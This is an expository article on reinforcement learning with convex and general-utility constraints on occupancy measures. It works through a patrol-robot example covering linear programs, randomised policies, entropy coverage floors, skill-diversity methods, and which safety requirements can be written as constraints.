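# Convex and general-utility constraints on occupancy measures in reinforcement learning

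## Occupancy measures and constrained Markov decision processes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act over many steps. Designers often add constraints to make the agent safe as well as successful. In the standard model, the constrained Markov decision process, each constraint caps an expected total cost, such as energy used or time spent near people. This cost is a weighted sum of the entries in the occupancy measure, a table of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Other requirements, such as a minimum spread of visits over many places or a maximum distance from a trusted policy's behaviour, depend on all the frequencies together in a way that no single list of costs per visit can reproduce. Many of these requirements are still convex functions of the frequencies, and much of the standard model's theory carries over to them.

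### The decision process and a patrol robot

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a distribution μ for the first state. The state and action sets are finite here. "Markov" means that the next state's probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) call such a policy stationary in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, to distinguish it from one that may depend on the whole history.

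In this example, a robot patrols three sites. Its state is its current site, and its action is the site for the next step, which may be the same one. Every move succeeds. The robot starts at each site with probability 1/3. It earns reward 1 for every step at site 1 and nothing elsewhere.

### Three ways to count visits

The occupancy measure d of a policy gives each state-action pair its share of the agent's time. Over a finite horizon of T steps the share is a plain average:

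d(s, a) = (1/T) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), for t = 1, …, T.

The long-run average version is the limit of this as T grows. That limit exists for every stationary policy, but not for every policy. For example, if a robot spends 1 step at site 1, then 10 at site 2, then 100 at site 1, and so on, the share of time it has spent at each site never converges. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, handle such cases by using the set of all limit points of the running average.

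The discounted version weights early steps more heavily, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. d can also be interpreted as the distribution of the last state-action pair in a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step.

The total mass of a state, summed over its actions, is d(s), and the robot's long-run shares at the three sites are (d1, d2, d3). The robot can achieve any split by ignoring its current site and choosing the next one with probabilities (d1, d2, d3). From the second step on, it is at site i with probability di, and the first step does not affect the long-run average. In the discounted version, the first step does affect the shares. If the robot picks its next site with probabilities (q1, q2, q3), its share at site i is (1 − γ)/3 + γqi, so with γ = 0.9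 no policy can bring a site's share below 1/30 or above 28/30. The rest of the patrol example uses long-run shares.

### The flow equations, and the way back to a policy

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent can be in a state only as often as it arrives there. For long-run averages this gives one equation per state:

Σₐ d(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′), where the right-hand sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′).

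The left side is the fraction of time spent in s, and the right side is the flow into s. The occupancy measure d must also be non-negative and sum to 1. In the discounted case, the right side becomes (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′), where the first term is the mass that enters through the initial distribution μ. Summing the discounted equation over all states shows that d sums to 1, so that condition no longer has to be imposed separately.

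A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, like a polygon but in any number of dimensions. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) defines the set of admissible occupancy measures as such a polytope. For the patrol, the possible site shares form a triangle, and each corner represents the robot spending all its time at one site.

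To go from d back to a policy, divide by the state's total mass:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s).

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) contains a short proof that this works in the discounted case. By construction, d(s, a) = d(s)π(a | s). Substituting this into the flow equations gives d = (1 − γ)μ + γdM, where d is now the row vector of state masses and M is the matrix of state transition probabilities under π. The only solution is d = (1 − γ)μ(I − γM)⁻¹. The occupancy measure of π satisfies the same equation, so it equals d. The proof also holds when the original d comes from a policy with memory, so memory doesn't help with any objective or constraint that depends on d alone.

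At a state with no mass, the formula gives 0/0, so it doesn't define the policy there. Zahavy and colleagues give every action equal probability at such states, while Luo and Pappas allow any choice. With discounting, the choice doesn't matter because the recovered policy never enters these states.

With long-run averages, the recovered policy may fail to produce the intended site shares. If d = (1, 0, 0) and the policy fills the gap at site 2 with "stay", a robot that starts at site 2 never reaches site 1. Luo and Pappas rule this out by assuming that the process is unichain, which means that every stationary policy has only one recurrent class, a group of states in which the agent can end up for good. The patrol is not unichain, because "stay where you are" has three such groups. Equal probabilities at the unvisited sites fix the case d = (1, 0, 0), but not every case. A table with mass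 0.6 on "stay at site 1" and 0.4 on "stay at site 2" satisfies the flow equations, yet from a uniform start the recovered policy, with equal probabilities at site 3, ends at each of the two sites with probability 1/2. The rule that ignores the current site does produce 0.6 and 0.4, because it spreads the same site shares over different actions.

### The constrained problem as a linear program

The expected reward at step t is the sum over all pairs of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a). Average over the steps, swap the two sums, and what remains is

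expected reward = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a).

This is the inner product of r and d. In the discounted case it equals 1 − γ times the total discounted reward. Expected costs work the same way, so a constrained MDP with K costs is the problem

maximise Σ r(s, a) d(s, a), subject to Σ cₖ(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ bₖ for k = 1, …, K, and the flow equations.

The objective and constraints are linear in d, so the problem is a linear program. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* give the discounted version and refer to Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs for the full treatment. A cap D on the total discounted cost becomes b = (1 − γ)D in the normalisation used here. In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) trace the modern form of the method, which optimises over occupancy measures rather than policies, to work by Borkar.

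In the patrol example, the unconstrained robot goes to site 1 and stays there, earning a reward of 1 per step. If its share of time there is capped at 0.6, the program is to maximise d1 subject to d1 ≤ 0.6, with three non-negative shares that sum to 1. The best value is 0.6, and every point on the segment from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.4) attains it, because the linear cap does not restrict how the remaining 0.4 is divided between sites 2 and 3. One optimal policy picks the next site with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another never visits site 3.

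Standard methods solve linear programs in polynomial time, under mild conditions on the numbers involved, but this guarantee is lost if the policy must be deterministic or if each cost has its own discount factor. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time on every instance. The proof turns the N vertices of a directed graph into states and its edges into actions, and gives a reward of 1 for each departure from a chosen vertex. A deterministic policy that starts there collects a total discounted reward of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it returns every N steps, which requires visiting every other vertex once in between. Two constraints can force the reward to equal this value, so finding a feasible policy means finding such a tour, which is a classic hard problem.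 When the costs have different discount factors, each factor has its own occupancy measure, so a single d is no longer enough to evaluate all the costs. Feinberg showed in 2000 that feasibility is NP-hard for m states and 2m − 1 constraints with distinct factors.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Without constraints some deterministic policy is always optimal. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners of the occupancy polytope belong to deterministic policies. A cap slices through the polytope and makes new corners, which need not belong to any of them. In the patrol, a deterministic rule that looks only at the current site gives site 1 a share of 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The best of these under the cap is 1/2, against 0.6 with randomisation. (A robot that could count its steps would manage 0.6 without a coin, by spending three steps in every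 five at site 1, so randomness here does the work of memory.)

The right amount of randomness can depend on where the agent starts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has an example with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both a main reward and a second reward, whose average must not fall below 0. An agent that starts on the left can stay and earn nothing, or cross over and earn +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If the agent starts on the left with probability β, and β is more than 1/2, it must stay there with probability at least (2β − 1)/β. For β = 0.8 this minimum is 0.75, and staying with that probability earns an average main reward of 0.4, twice what the only feasible deterministic policy earns. For β = 0.6 the minimum is 1/3. No stationary policy is best for both values of β, whereas an unconstrained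 MDP always has a policy that is best from every state. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, list the lack of a uniformly optimal policy among the reasons why convergence proofs for games with such policies do not carry over to constrained MDPs.

With K constraints, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is enough to achieve the optimum. Some optimal d is a corner of the sliced polytope. At most K caps are needed to determine that corner, so it lies on a face of the original polytope of dimension at most K, and any point on such a face is a weighted average of at most K + 1 of the face's corners (Carathéodory's theorem). Piunovskiy and Zhang prove the same bound, under mild conditions, for much more general state and action spaces and for undiscounted total costs. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with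 Constraints* (2012) cites a result of Feinberg and Rothblum that the policies can be chosen to form a sequence in which each differs from the next at exactly one state.

The patrol has one constraint and so needs two policies. Let the first always choose site 1, with shares (1, 0, 0). Let the second go from site 1 to site 2 and from anywhere else to site 1, with shares (1/2, 1/2, 0). They differ only at site 1, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give (0.6, 0.4, 0). The robot can draw one of the two at the start with those probabilities and keep it, or it can toss a coin at every visit to site 1. The coin then needs a different bias. If b is the weight on the first policy, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time that the two policies spend at the state where they differ, Luo and Pappas show that the first policy's action needs probability

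α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂).

Here that is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. The robot stays at site 1 one time in three.

A policy that randomises at every visit to a state may have to do so indefinitely. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) constructs optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomisation along any trajectory. Choosing a policy at random at the start requires only one random choice, but while the expected occupancy shares meet the cap, a particular run may exceed it.

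The number of policies in the mixture need never exceed the number of constraints plus one, and redundant constraints lower this limit. In *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, Sun and Pappas (2026) study K sensors on a shared channel, with a transmission budget for each sensor and one for the whole system. These K + 1 constraints would suggest K + 2 policies, but K + 1 suffice because total transmissions are the sum of the sensors' transmissions. Their problem, like the patrol, is not unichain, so they mix pairs of a policy and a recurrent class. In the patrol, the policy "stay where you are" would count as three such pairs.

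### Convex in d, not in the policy

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A function f is convex if, for any two points x and y and any weight w between 0 and 1,

f(wx + (1 − w)y) ≤ wf(x) + (1 − w)f(y).

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph, and concave if the segment never rises above it. A linear function is both. The points where a convex function is at or below a given level form a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

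If g is convex, the occupancy measures d that satisfy g(d) ≤ 0 form a convex set, so every local maximum of a concave objective over that set is a global maximum. The linear program is the simplest case. Replacing a linear constraint with a convex one, such as a lower bound on the entropy of the visitation distribution, preserves this property.

Convexity fails when the variable is the policy. For example, two patrol policies might both stay at site 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise move to site 2. Under the first, the robot goes from site 2 to site 3 and stays there forever. Under the second, it stays at site 2 forever, but would go from site 3 to site 1. Both policies give site 1 a long-run share of zero, below the cap of 0.6. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that moves from site 2 to site 3 with probability 0.5 at each step, and from site 3 to site 1 with the same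 probability. Each round then averages 10 steps at site 1, 2 at site 2 and 2 at site 3, so the share of site 1 is 10/14, or about 0.71. The averaged policy therefore violates the cap even though both original policies satisfy it, whereas an average of their occupancy measures would still put nothing on site 1.

In the formula d = (1 − γ)μ(I − γM)⁻¹, the policy enters through M, inside a matrix inverse, so changing the action at one state changes how often the agent reaches all the others. Expected reward, though linear in d, is therefore not concave in the policy, as Ding and colleagues note. For a small problem with known transition probabilities, one can solve for d and then divide to recover the policy. An algorithm that adjusts a policy's parameters directly has to work with a problem that is not convex in the policy, even though it is convex in d.

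## What makes a constraint convex: state coverage and diversity

A convex constrained MDP keeps the flow equations of the linear program but allows curved functions in place of the total reward and the cost caps. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, define it as the problem

maximise f(d), subject to g(d) ≤ 0 and d in the occupancy polytope,

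where f is concave and g is convex. In the standard constrained MDP both are linear. Several constraints fit the same form, because the largest of several convex functions is itself convex. The patrol below combines a linear reward with a curved constraint, while Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, maximise a curved objective, the entropy of d, under constraints such as a cost cap or a limit on the distance from an expert's behaviour.

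A general utility may be neither convex nor concave. Without that structure, an algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum, and two occupancy measures can satisfy a constraint that their average violates. Feasibility depends on the shape of the set of allowed occupancy measures, not on the formula that describes it. The constraint √d1 ≤ √0.6 uses a concave function, but it allows the same occupancy measures as d1 ≤ 0.6. The standard duality theory applies only to the second version, so it helps to rewrite such a constraint before solving the problem.

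Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues describe constraints differently in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*. At each step the agent receives a vector of measurements, which might include the distance travelled, a 1 if it hits a rock, and a 1 for the grid cell it is in. The expected discounted sum of these vectors must lie in a convex set C. This sum is a linear function of d, so the occupancy measures that meet the requirement form a convex set. Conversely, if the designer uses one indicator per state-action pair, the sum is d itself, up to the factor 1/(1 − γ), so the designer can require d to lie in any convex set. For finite processes, the two descriptions can therefore express the same constraints.

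Miryoosefi and colleagues look for any policy that satisfies the constraint given by C, by playing a game against an ordinary reward-maximising learner. They include a reward only as an additional measurement with a lower bound, which a binary search can raise. Ying and colleagues instead maximise the reward subject to a constraint on the distance from d to C, which is convex in d.

### Three requirements on coverage

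The simplest way to make an agent spread its time over the states is to require a minimum share m(s) for each state, d(s) ≥ m(s). This constraint is linear in d(s, a) because d(s) is the sum of d(s, a) over the actions. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) study such lower bounds, as well as upper bounds, in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples routes electric vehicles through Manhattan with an upper bound on the density of vehicles at each charging station.

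Floors and ceilings can be infeasible. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) gives a quick check: the floors must sum to at most 1 and the ceilings to at least 1. Constraints that pass may still be infeasible because of the dynamics. In the discounted patrol with γ = 0.9, a floor of 0.95 at site 1 passes, but no policy can raise site 1's share above 28/30, or about 0.933.

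Qin and colleagues describe ordinary cost caps as a special case of density constraints. That is true only if one constraint may combine the densities of several states. For example, "no more time at site 2 than at site 3" is a linear constraint, and the time splits (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) across sites 1, 2 and 3 all satisfy it. Any separate floors and ceilings on each site's share that allow these three splits must also allow (1/2, 1/2, 0), which violates the constraint.

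A second way to demand coverage is a floor on the entropy of the state shares,

H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s).

The entropy H(d) is 0 when the agent spends all its time in one state and reaches its maximum, ln n nats, when the agent divides its time equally among n states. The constraint H(d) ≥ h is convex because −H is a sum of terms of the form x ln x, which is convex since its second derivative, 1/x, is positive. Therefore −H is convex, and so is g(d) = h − H(d).

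The entropy floor is not a linear constraint. The occupancy measures that violate a linear constraint form a convex set, so no average of them can satisfy it. In the patrol, staying at any one site for good gives an entropy of 0, but the equal mixture of the three gives ln 3, or about 1.099, which satisfies a floor of 1 nat. Finitely many linear constraints can't reproduce this floor exactly either. They would give the accepted region straight edges, and entropy would have to equal 1 all along each edge. But entropy is strictly concave, so it is higher in the middle of a segment than at two ends of equal entropy.

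A ceiling on entropy, which a designer might use to keep the robot's location predictable, is not a convex constraint. The splits (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have entropies of about 0.693 and 0, both below a ceiling of 1. Mixing them with weights 2/3 and 1/3 gives the uniform split, whose entropy of about 1.099 exceeds the ceiling.

Entropy over states can rank policies differently from entropy over state-action pairs, which Wolf and colleagues use. A robot that cycles through sites 1, 2 and 3 covers every site and has entropy ln 3 by either measure. A robot that chooses between sites 1 and 2 with equal probability at each step, and never visits site 3, has a state entropy of only ln 2. But it divides its time evenly over four pairs of site and move, so its entropy over pairs is ln 4, higher than the first robot's. State entropy is therefore the safer choice for coverage, and the rest of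 the patrol example uses it.

Entropy first drew attention here as an objective. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) ask what an agent should learn in an environment that gives no reward. One of their answers is a policy whose state distribution is as even as possible. Their approach extends to any sufficiently smooth concave function of that distribution. They also use a six-state process to prove that the entropy, like expected reward, is not a concave function of the policy.

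### The patrol with an entropy floor

Let the robot earn 1 per step at site 1, as before, and replace the cap on that site with the requirement H(d) ≥ 1. For any given d1, the entropy is highest when the other two sites share the remaining time equally. The best d1 is therefore the largest p that satisfies

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/2) ≥ 1,

which is p ≈ 0.550. The shares are about (0.55, 0.225, 0.225). Unlike the cap of 0.6, the entropy floor has a single best split.

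If sites 1 and 2 give the same reward and site 3 gives none, the robot should spend as little time at site 3 as the floor permits, which requires dividing the rest equally between sites 1 and 2. With p now as the share of site 3, the smaller solution of the same equation is p ≈ 0.139, so the split is about (0.4305, 0.4305, 0.139). No site's share can be lower than about 0.139 under this floor, whatever the rewards.

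A linear floor of 0.225 per site gives the same answer as the entropy floor in the first case but not in the second. The table also includes a linear floor of 0.139 for comparison.

| Constraint | Best reward, site 1 paid | Best reward, sites 1 and 2 paid | Smallest share at site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy at least 1 nat | 0.550 | 0.861 | 0.139 |
| Every share at least 0.225 | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.225 |
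| Every share at least 0.139 | 0.722 | 0.861 | 0.139 |

The entropy floor lets the robot neglect one site if it treats the other two evenly, a trade that linear floors don't allow. A linear floor of 0.225 per site guarantees an entropy of at least 1, because every corner of the linear floor's region meets the entropy floor and the entropy floor's region is convex. The looser floor of 0.139 doesn't guarantee this, because it accepts (0.722, 0.139, 0.139), whose entropy is about 0.78. If site 3 has a door that someone must check, the linear floor is the right constraint. An entropy floor makes sense when no site matters more than another and only the overall spread counts.

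The curved constraint can also require more randomisation than a linear one. With one linear cap, a mixture of two deterministic policies is always enough. If the three sites give rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the best split under the entropy floor is about (0.529, 0.300, 0.171). No mixture of two deterministic patrol policies gives these shares, so the robot needs three.

### When an entropy floor lets a state go unvisited

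If one of n states has a share of zero, the entropy is at most ln(n − 1), reached when the agent divides its time equally among the others. An entropy floor above ln(n − 1) therefore forces the agent to visit every state, while any lower or equal floor lets it skip one if the dynamics allow it to spread its time evenly over the rest. In the patrol, the threshold is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so the floor of 1 nat forces the agent to visit every state.

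As the number of states n grows, the threshold gets closer to the maximum. The gap between ln n and ln(n − 1) is roughly 1/n, so with 100 states an entropy floor must be within about 0.01 nats of the maximum to guarantee a visit to every state. With 1,000 states, even a floor at 90% of the maximum (about 6.22 nats) allows an agent to divide its time equally among 502 states and never visit the other 498.

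Hazan and colleagues suggest another convex measure of spread, the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, −(1/n) Σ ln d(s), and note that it may push harder towards even coverage. It goes to infinity as any share goes to zero, so capping it at c keeps every share at or above e⁻ⁿᶜ. In the patrol, (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) just meets a cap of about 1.194. Under that cap, the share of site 3 can fall no lower than about 0.157, compared with 0.139 under the entropy floor.

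Miryoosefi and colleagues use Euclidean distance instead. In their experiment, a simulated Mars rover must cross a grid to a goal with at most a 0.2 probability of hitting a rock and a reward of at least −0.17. A third constraint keeps the vector of visit frequencies within 0.12 of the uniform distribution over the rock-free cells in the upper-right triangle of the grid. They chose 0.12 so that the rover would not meet this constraint by accident. With it, their algorithm found a policy that covered more of the grid and still met the other two constraints.

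Like a moderate entropy floor, this limit doesn't guarantee a visit to any particular cell. An agent that skips one of n target cells and divides its time equally among the others is at distance 1/√(n(n − 1)) from uniform, which is below 0.12 when n is at least 9. The triangle in the rover's 8-by-8 grid has well over 9 cells.

### Goals that no fixed reward can match

A reward cannot always replace a constraint in producing the desired spread of state visits. Zahavy and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that, for some MDP and some convex function f, no fixed reward r(s, a) has the same set of optimal occupancy measures as the problem of minimising f.

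The proof is that every reward has an optimal deterministic policy, but some convex f, such as the negative entropy of d, do not. In the patrol, the entropy over state-action pairs is highest, at ln 9, when the policy spends equal time on each of the nine pairs of site and move. A deterministic policy uses one move per site, so it puts mass on at most three pairs and has an entropy of at most ln 3.

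This argument relies on the entropy of the pairs. It fails for the entropy of the sites alone, because the deterministic cycle 1, 2, 3 maximizes that entropy and is therefore optimal. The argument does hold for the patrol with a reward at site 1 and a floor of 1 nat on the site entropy. The best share for site 1 is then about 0.55, and deterministic policies can produce only five shares, none of which is optimal. The linear cap of 0.6 also has an optimum that no deterministic policy attains, so even a linear constraint can create a goal that no fixed reward can express.

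If the reward depends only on the site, the objective is linear in the share of time spent at each site. The split (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) lies inside the triangle of possible shares, and a linear function can have its maximum at an interior point only if it is constant. The reward would therefore have to be equal at all three sites, which would make every policy optimal, including one that stays at site 3 forever. The lemma covers only a single fixed reward, so it does not rule out methods that change the reward from round to round and average the resulting policies.

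### Replacing a curve with many linear costs

Every closed convex set is an intersection of half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. Each half-space is one linear constraint, so a convex constraint amounts to a list of cost caps, usually an infinite one. For entropy the list has a simple form. A concave function lies on or below each of its tangents, and the tangent to H at a distribution e is −Σ d(s) ln e(s). The floor H(d) ≥ 1 is therefore equivalent to

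−Σ d(s) ln e(s) ≥ 1 for every distribution e.

Each e defines an ordinary cost, ln e(s) per visit to s, with a cap of −1.

In the patrol example, setting e = (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) gives the constraint d1 ≤ 0.55, and setting e = (0.4305, 0.4305, 0.139) gives d3 ≥ 0.139. Repeating both for the other sites gives six linear constraints, which keep every share between 0.139 and 0.55. The points that satisfy all six form a hexagon that contains the true region. Entropy is lowest at the hexagon's corners, such as (0.55, 0.311, 0.139), so the six constraints guarantee only about 0.966 nats instead of 1.

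Tangent constraints allow every occupancy measure that meets the original floor, but also some that fall below it. To guarantee the original floor, a designer can tighten the caps or use a polygon that fits inside the region. The floor of 0.225 per site defines such a polygon, and it lowers the best reward from 0.861 to 0.775 when sites 1 and 2 both give reward.

By a classical result in convex geometry, approximating a smooth rounded body in m dimensions to within ε takes a number of half-spaces that grows like (1/ε) to the power (m − 1)/2. The patrol needs relatively few because the shares of its three sites vary in only two dimensions, which makes the exponent 1/2. With 64 grid cells, the shares vary in up to 63 dimensions, so the exponent can reach 31.

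One cost constraint per state can be too many. Qin and colleagues point out that a method based on cost functions needs a separate value function (the expected future cost from each state) and a separate inequality for every state that has its own bound, and infinitely many of both if the state space is continuous. Their method still keeps multipliers for each state, but adds them to the reward, so a standard algorithm needs to learn only one value function.

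An algorithm can also generate half-spaces as it needs them. Miryoosefi and colleagues use a vector that selects one half-space at a time, and they update it after each round. Adding the coverage constraint to the rover's task lengthened this vector from 2 entries to 66, one more for each of the 64 cells. A reasonably accurate fixed list of caps would have been far longer. They report that updating the vector takes far less time than training the policy, a network with 8,704 parameters.

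### Diversity among several policies

Coverage concerns how one policy divides its time among states. A designer may instead want several policies that behave differently from one another, for example to have alternatives if the environment changes. This diversity requirement isn't convex, though it looks similar to coverage.

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known method for this, DIAYN, which learns a set of "skills" without any reward from the environment. At the start of each episode, DIAYN draws a skill z at random, and the policy acts according to z throughout. A classifier q infers the skill from the states the agent visits, and the agent receives a reward of ln q(z | s) − ln p(z) in state s, where p(z) is the probability of drawing z. The reward is therefore higher in states that make the skill easier to identify. In simulation,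 the method produced running, flipping and hopping.

Apart from a term that encourages random actions, DIAYN maximises the mutual information between skill and state, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill. Zahavy and colleagues rewrite it as

I = Σ p(z) KL(dᶻ ‖ d̄), where d̄ = Σ p(z) dᶻ.

Here dᶻ is the state distribution of skill z, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, so I is a convex function of the skills' occupancy measures. Maximising I is therefore not a convex problem, although minimising it would be.

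For example, with two equally likely skills in the patrol, I reaches its maximum of ln 2 when skill A stays at site 1 and skill B at site 2, because the site then determines the skill. Swapping the skills gives another optimum, but averaging the two solutions gives both skills the shares (1/2, 1/2, 0), and I falls to 0. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the optimum on gridworlds divides the states evenly among the skills, but it does not matter which skill gets which part, so the skills can be swapped there too.

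Requiring a minimum difference between policies therefore fails the test for a convex constraint, while setting a maximum passes. For a single policy's entropy, a minimum passes and a maximum fails. Zahavy and colleagues observe that GAIL, an algorithm that imitates an expert, minimises the same quantity that DIAYN maximises, with the expert as one of two skills. For a non-convex goal, their method gives upper and lower bounds on the best value, but these can be far apart. If the method's rounds alternated between the two patrol assignments, the average would have I = 0, although I = ln 2 is attainable.

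Part of the difficulty comes from fixing the number of skills and their probabilities in advance. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) treat every policy as a candidate skill and choose only the probabilities. Mutual information is concave in those probabilities for a fixed list of candidates, so the problem is convex again, although the list may be very long. They prove that every policy with positive probability lies at a corner of the polytope of state distributions and is therefore the best policy for some reward. The selected policies may not include every corner, so the best policy for other rewards may be missing. In their three-state examples, some processes yield three distinct skills and another yields only two.

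If the method also optimizes the probability of choosing each skill, the designer can't control how many skills are learned. DIAYN therefore keeps the probabilities uniform. Variational Intrinsic Control, an earlier method, learned them. In a test on a simulated running robot, it soon sampled only a handful of skills, and the rest stopped improving.

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, keep diversity as the objective and put the task reward into a constraint. DOMiNO looks for n policies that are as different as possible, each of which earns at least a fraction α of the best achievable reward v*:

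maximise Diversity(d¹, …, dⁿ), subject to Σ r(s, a) dⁱ(s, a) ≥ αv* for every i.

The constraints are linear, so only the objective is non-convex. One version of the objective sums each policy's squared distance to its nearest neighbour, where distance is measured between the policies' average features, such as joint positions. Its gradient serves as an extra reward for behaving unlike that neighbour. A second version multiplies this reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is a target distance. The extra reward is then zero at the target and pulls policies back together beyond it.

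With two policies, reward only at site 1 and α = 0.9, the patrol robot must spend at least 0.9 of its time at site 1 under both policies. The time shares (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) are as far apart as this allows, with a squared distance of 0.02. Averaging this pair with the same pair in reverse order again makes the two policies identical, so the near-optimality constraint doesn't remove the non-convexity.

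The DOMiNO paper states that its diversity objectives do not give convex problems and that it applies convex methods to them as an experiment. Any solution of the DOMiNO problem is near-optimal by definition, but no theorem shows that the algorithm finds one. The algorithm also has to estimate the optimal value v* during training, using one policy in the set that is trained only on the task reward.

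The constraint held in the experiments. With α = 0.9, on a task that rewards a simulated walker for standing, the ten policies stood on both legs, on either leg, or with the legs spread. Lowering α gave more diverse sets. A fixed weighted sum of reward and diversity was much harder to control, because changing the weight made the outcome jump from all diversity and no quality to all quality and no diversity. After large changes to the walker or its surroundings, the best of the ten policies earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained on the task reward alone.

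## Which safety requirements can be written this way

Three questions decide how a safety requirement fits into this framework.

1. Is it a function of d at all? If two policies can have the same occupancy measure while only one of them meets the requirement, no condition on d can express it.
2. Is it convex? Any average of acceptable occupancy measures must be acceptable too.
3. Is it only linear in disguise? If finitely many linear inequalities describe the same set, a standard constrained MDP is enough, however curved the original formula looks.

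The table shows whether each requirement in this section can be written as a convex or general-utility constraint on occupancy measures. In the formulas, c is a cost per step, π₀ is a trusted reference policy and d₀ is its occupancy measure.

| Requirement | Formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost varies little between runs | none in d | Not a function of d |
| Site 2 before site 3 | none in d | Linear in an enlarged state |
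| Small chance of ever reaching a bad state | none in d | Linear in an enlarged state |
| Little time in region B | Σ d(s) over B ≤ b | Linear |
| Few incidents c per delivery u | Σ c·d ≤ b Σ u·d | Linear |
| Two groups get similar total benefits r₁ and r₂ | −ε ≤ Σ (r₁ − r₂)·d ≤ ε | Linear |
| Low variance of cost per step | Σ c²·d − (Σ c·d)² ≤ v | Not convex |
| Low average cost of the worst steps | min over t of t + (1/β) Σ max(c − t, 0)·d ≤ v | Not convex; linear for fixed t |
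| Total variation distance from d₀ at most τ | Σ max(d − d₀, 0) ≤ τ | Linear |
| Wasserstein distance from d₀ at most τ | cheapest transport of d₀ to d ≤ τ | Linear, with extra variables |
| KL divergence from d₀ at most τ | Σ d ln(d/d₀) ≤ τ | Convex |
| Chi-squared divergence from d₀ at most τ | Σ (d − d₀)²/d₀ ≤ τ | Convex |
| Actions close to π₀ in visited states | Σ d ln(π/π₀) ≤ τ | Convex |
| Distance from a bad policy at least τ | KL(d‖d_bad) ≥ τ | Not convex |

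### Requirements that depend on more than d

Two patrol robots can behave differently and still have the same occupancy measure d. The first robot stays where it is if it starts at site 1 or site 3. If it starts at site 2, it moves to one of those sites with equal probability and stays there. The second robot alternates between sites 1 and 3 in stints of 1, 2, 3, … steps, so the fraction of its time spent moving tends to zero. For both robots, d has half its mass on "stay at site 1" and half on "stay at site 3".

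If site 1 gives a reward of 1 per step, the first robot's average reward is 1 in half of its runs and 0 in the other half, while the second robot's is 1/2 in every run. The spread of total return is therefore not a function of d. Neither is the probability of ever visiting site 3, which is 1/2 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

The second robot needs memory. This matters for the test because, with discounting, even the spread of return is technically a function of d among stationary policies alone. A stationary policy's d determines its actions in every state it visits, and so the probability of every possible run. But the convex theory relies on averages of occupancy measures. A robot that picks one of two policies at random at the start has the average of their d's, but not the same spread of return as the stationary policy with that d. It is safer to apply the test to all policies,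 including those with memory.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective, including arbitrary functions of d. The comparison covers only stationary policies and finite environments. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. A constraint is a coarse ranking that places the acceptable policies above the rest.

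Subramani and colleagues prove that several popular formalisms can each express a task that the others cannot. These include temporal logic, whose formulas are true or false of a whole run, and regularised reinforcement learning, which subtracts a function of each state's action probabilities from the reward. They suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms in their ordering is tractable to optimise in general. Convex constraints on the occupancy measure d express a narrower range of tasks, but standard methods can solve the resulting problem.

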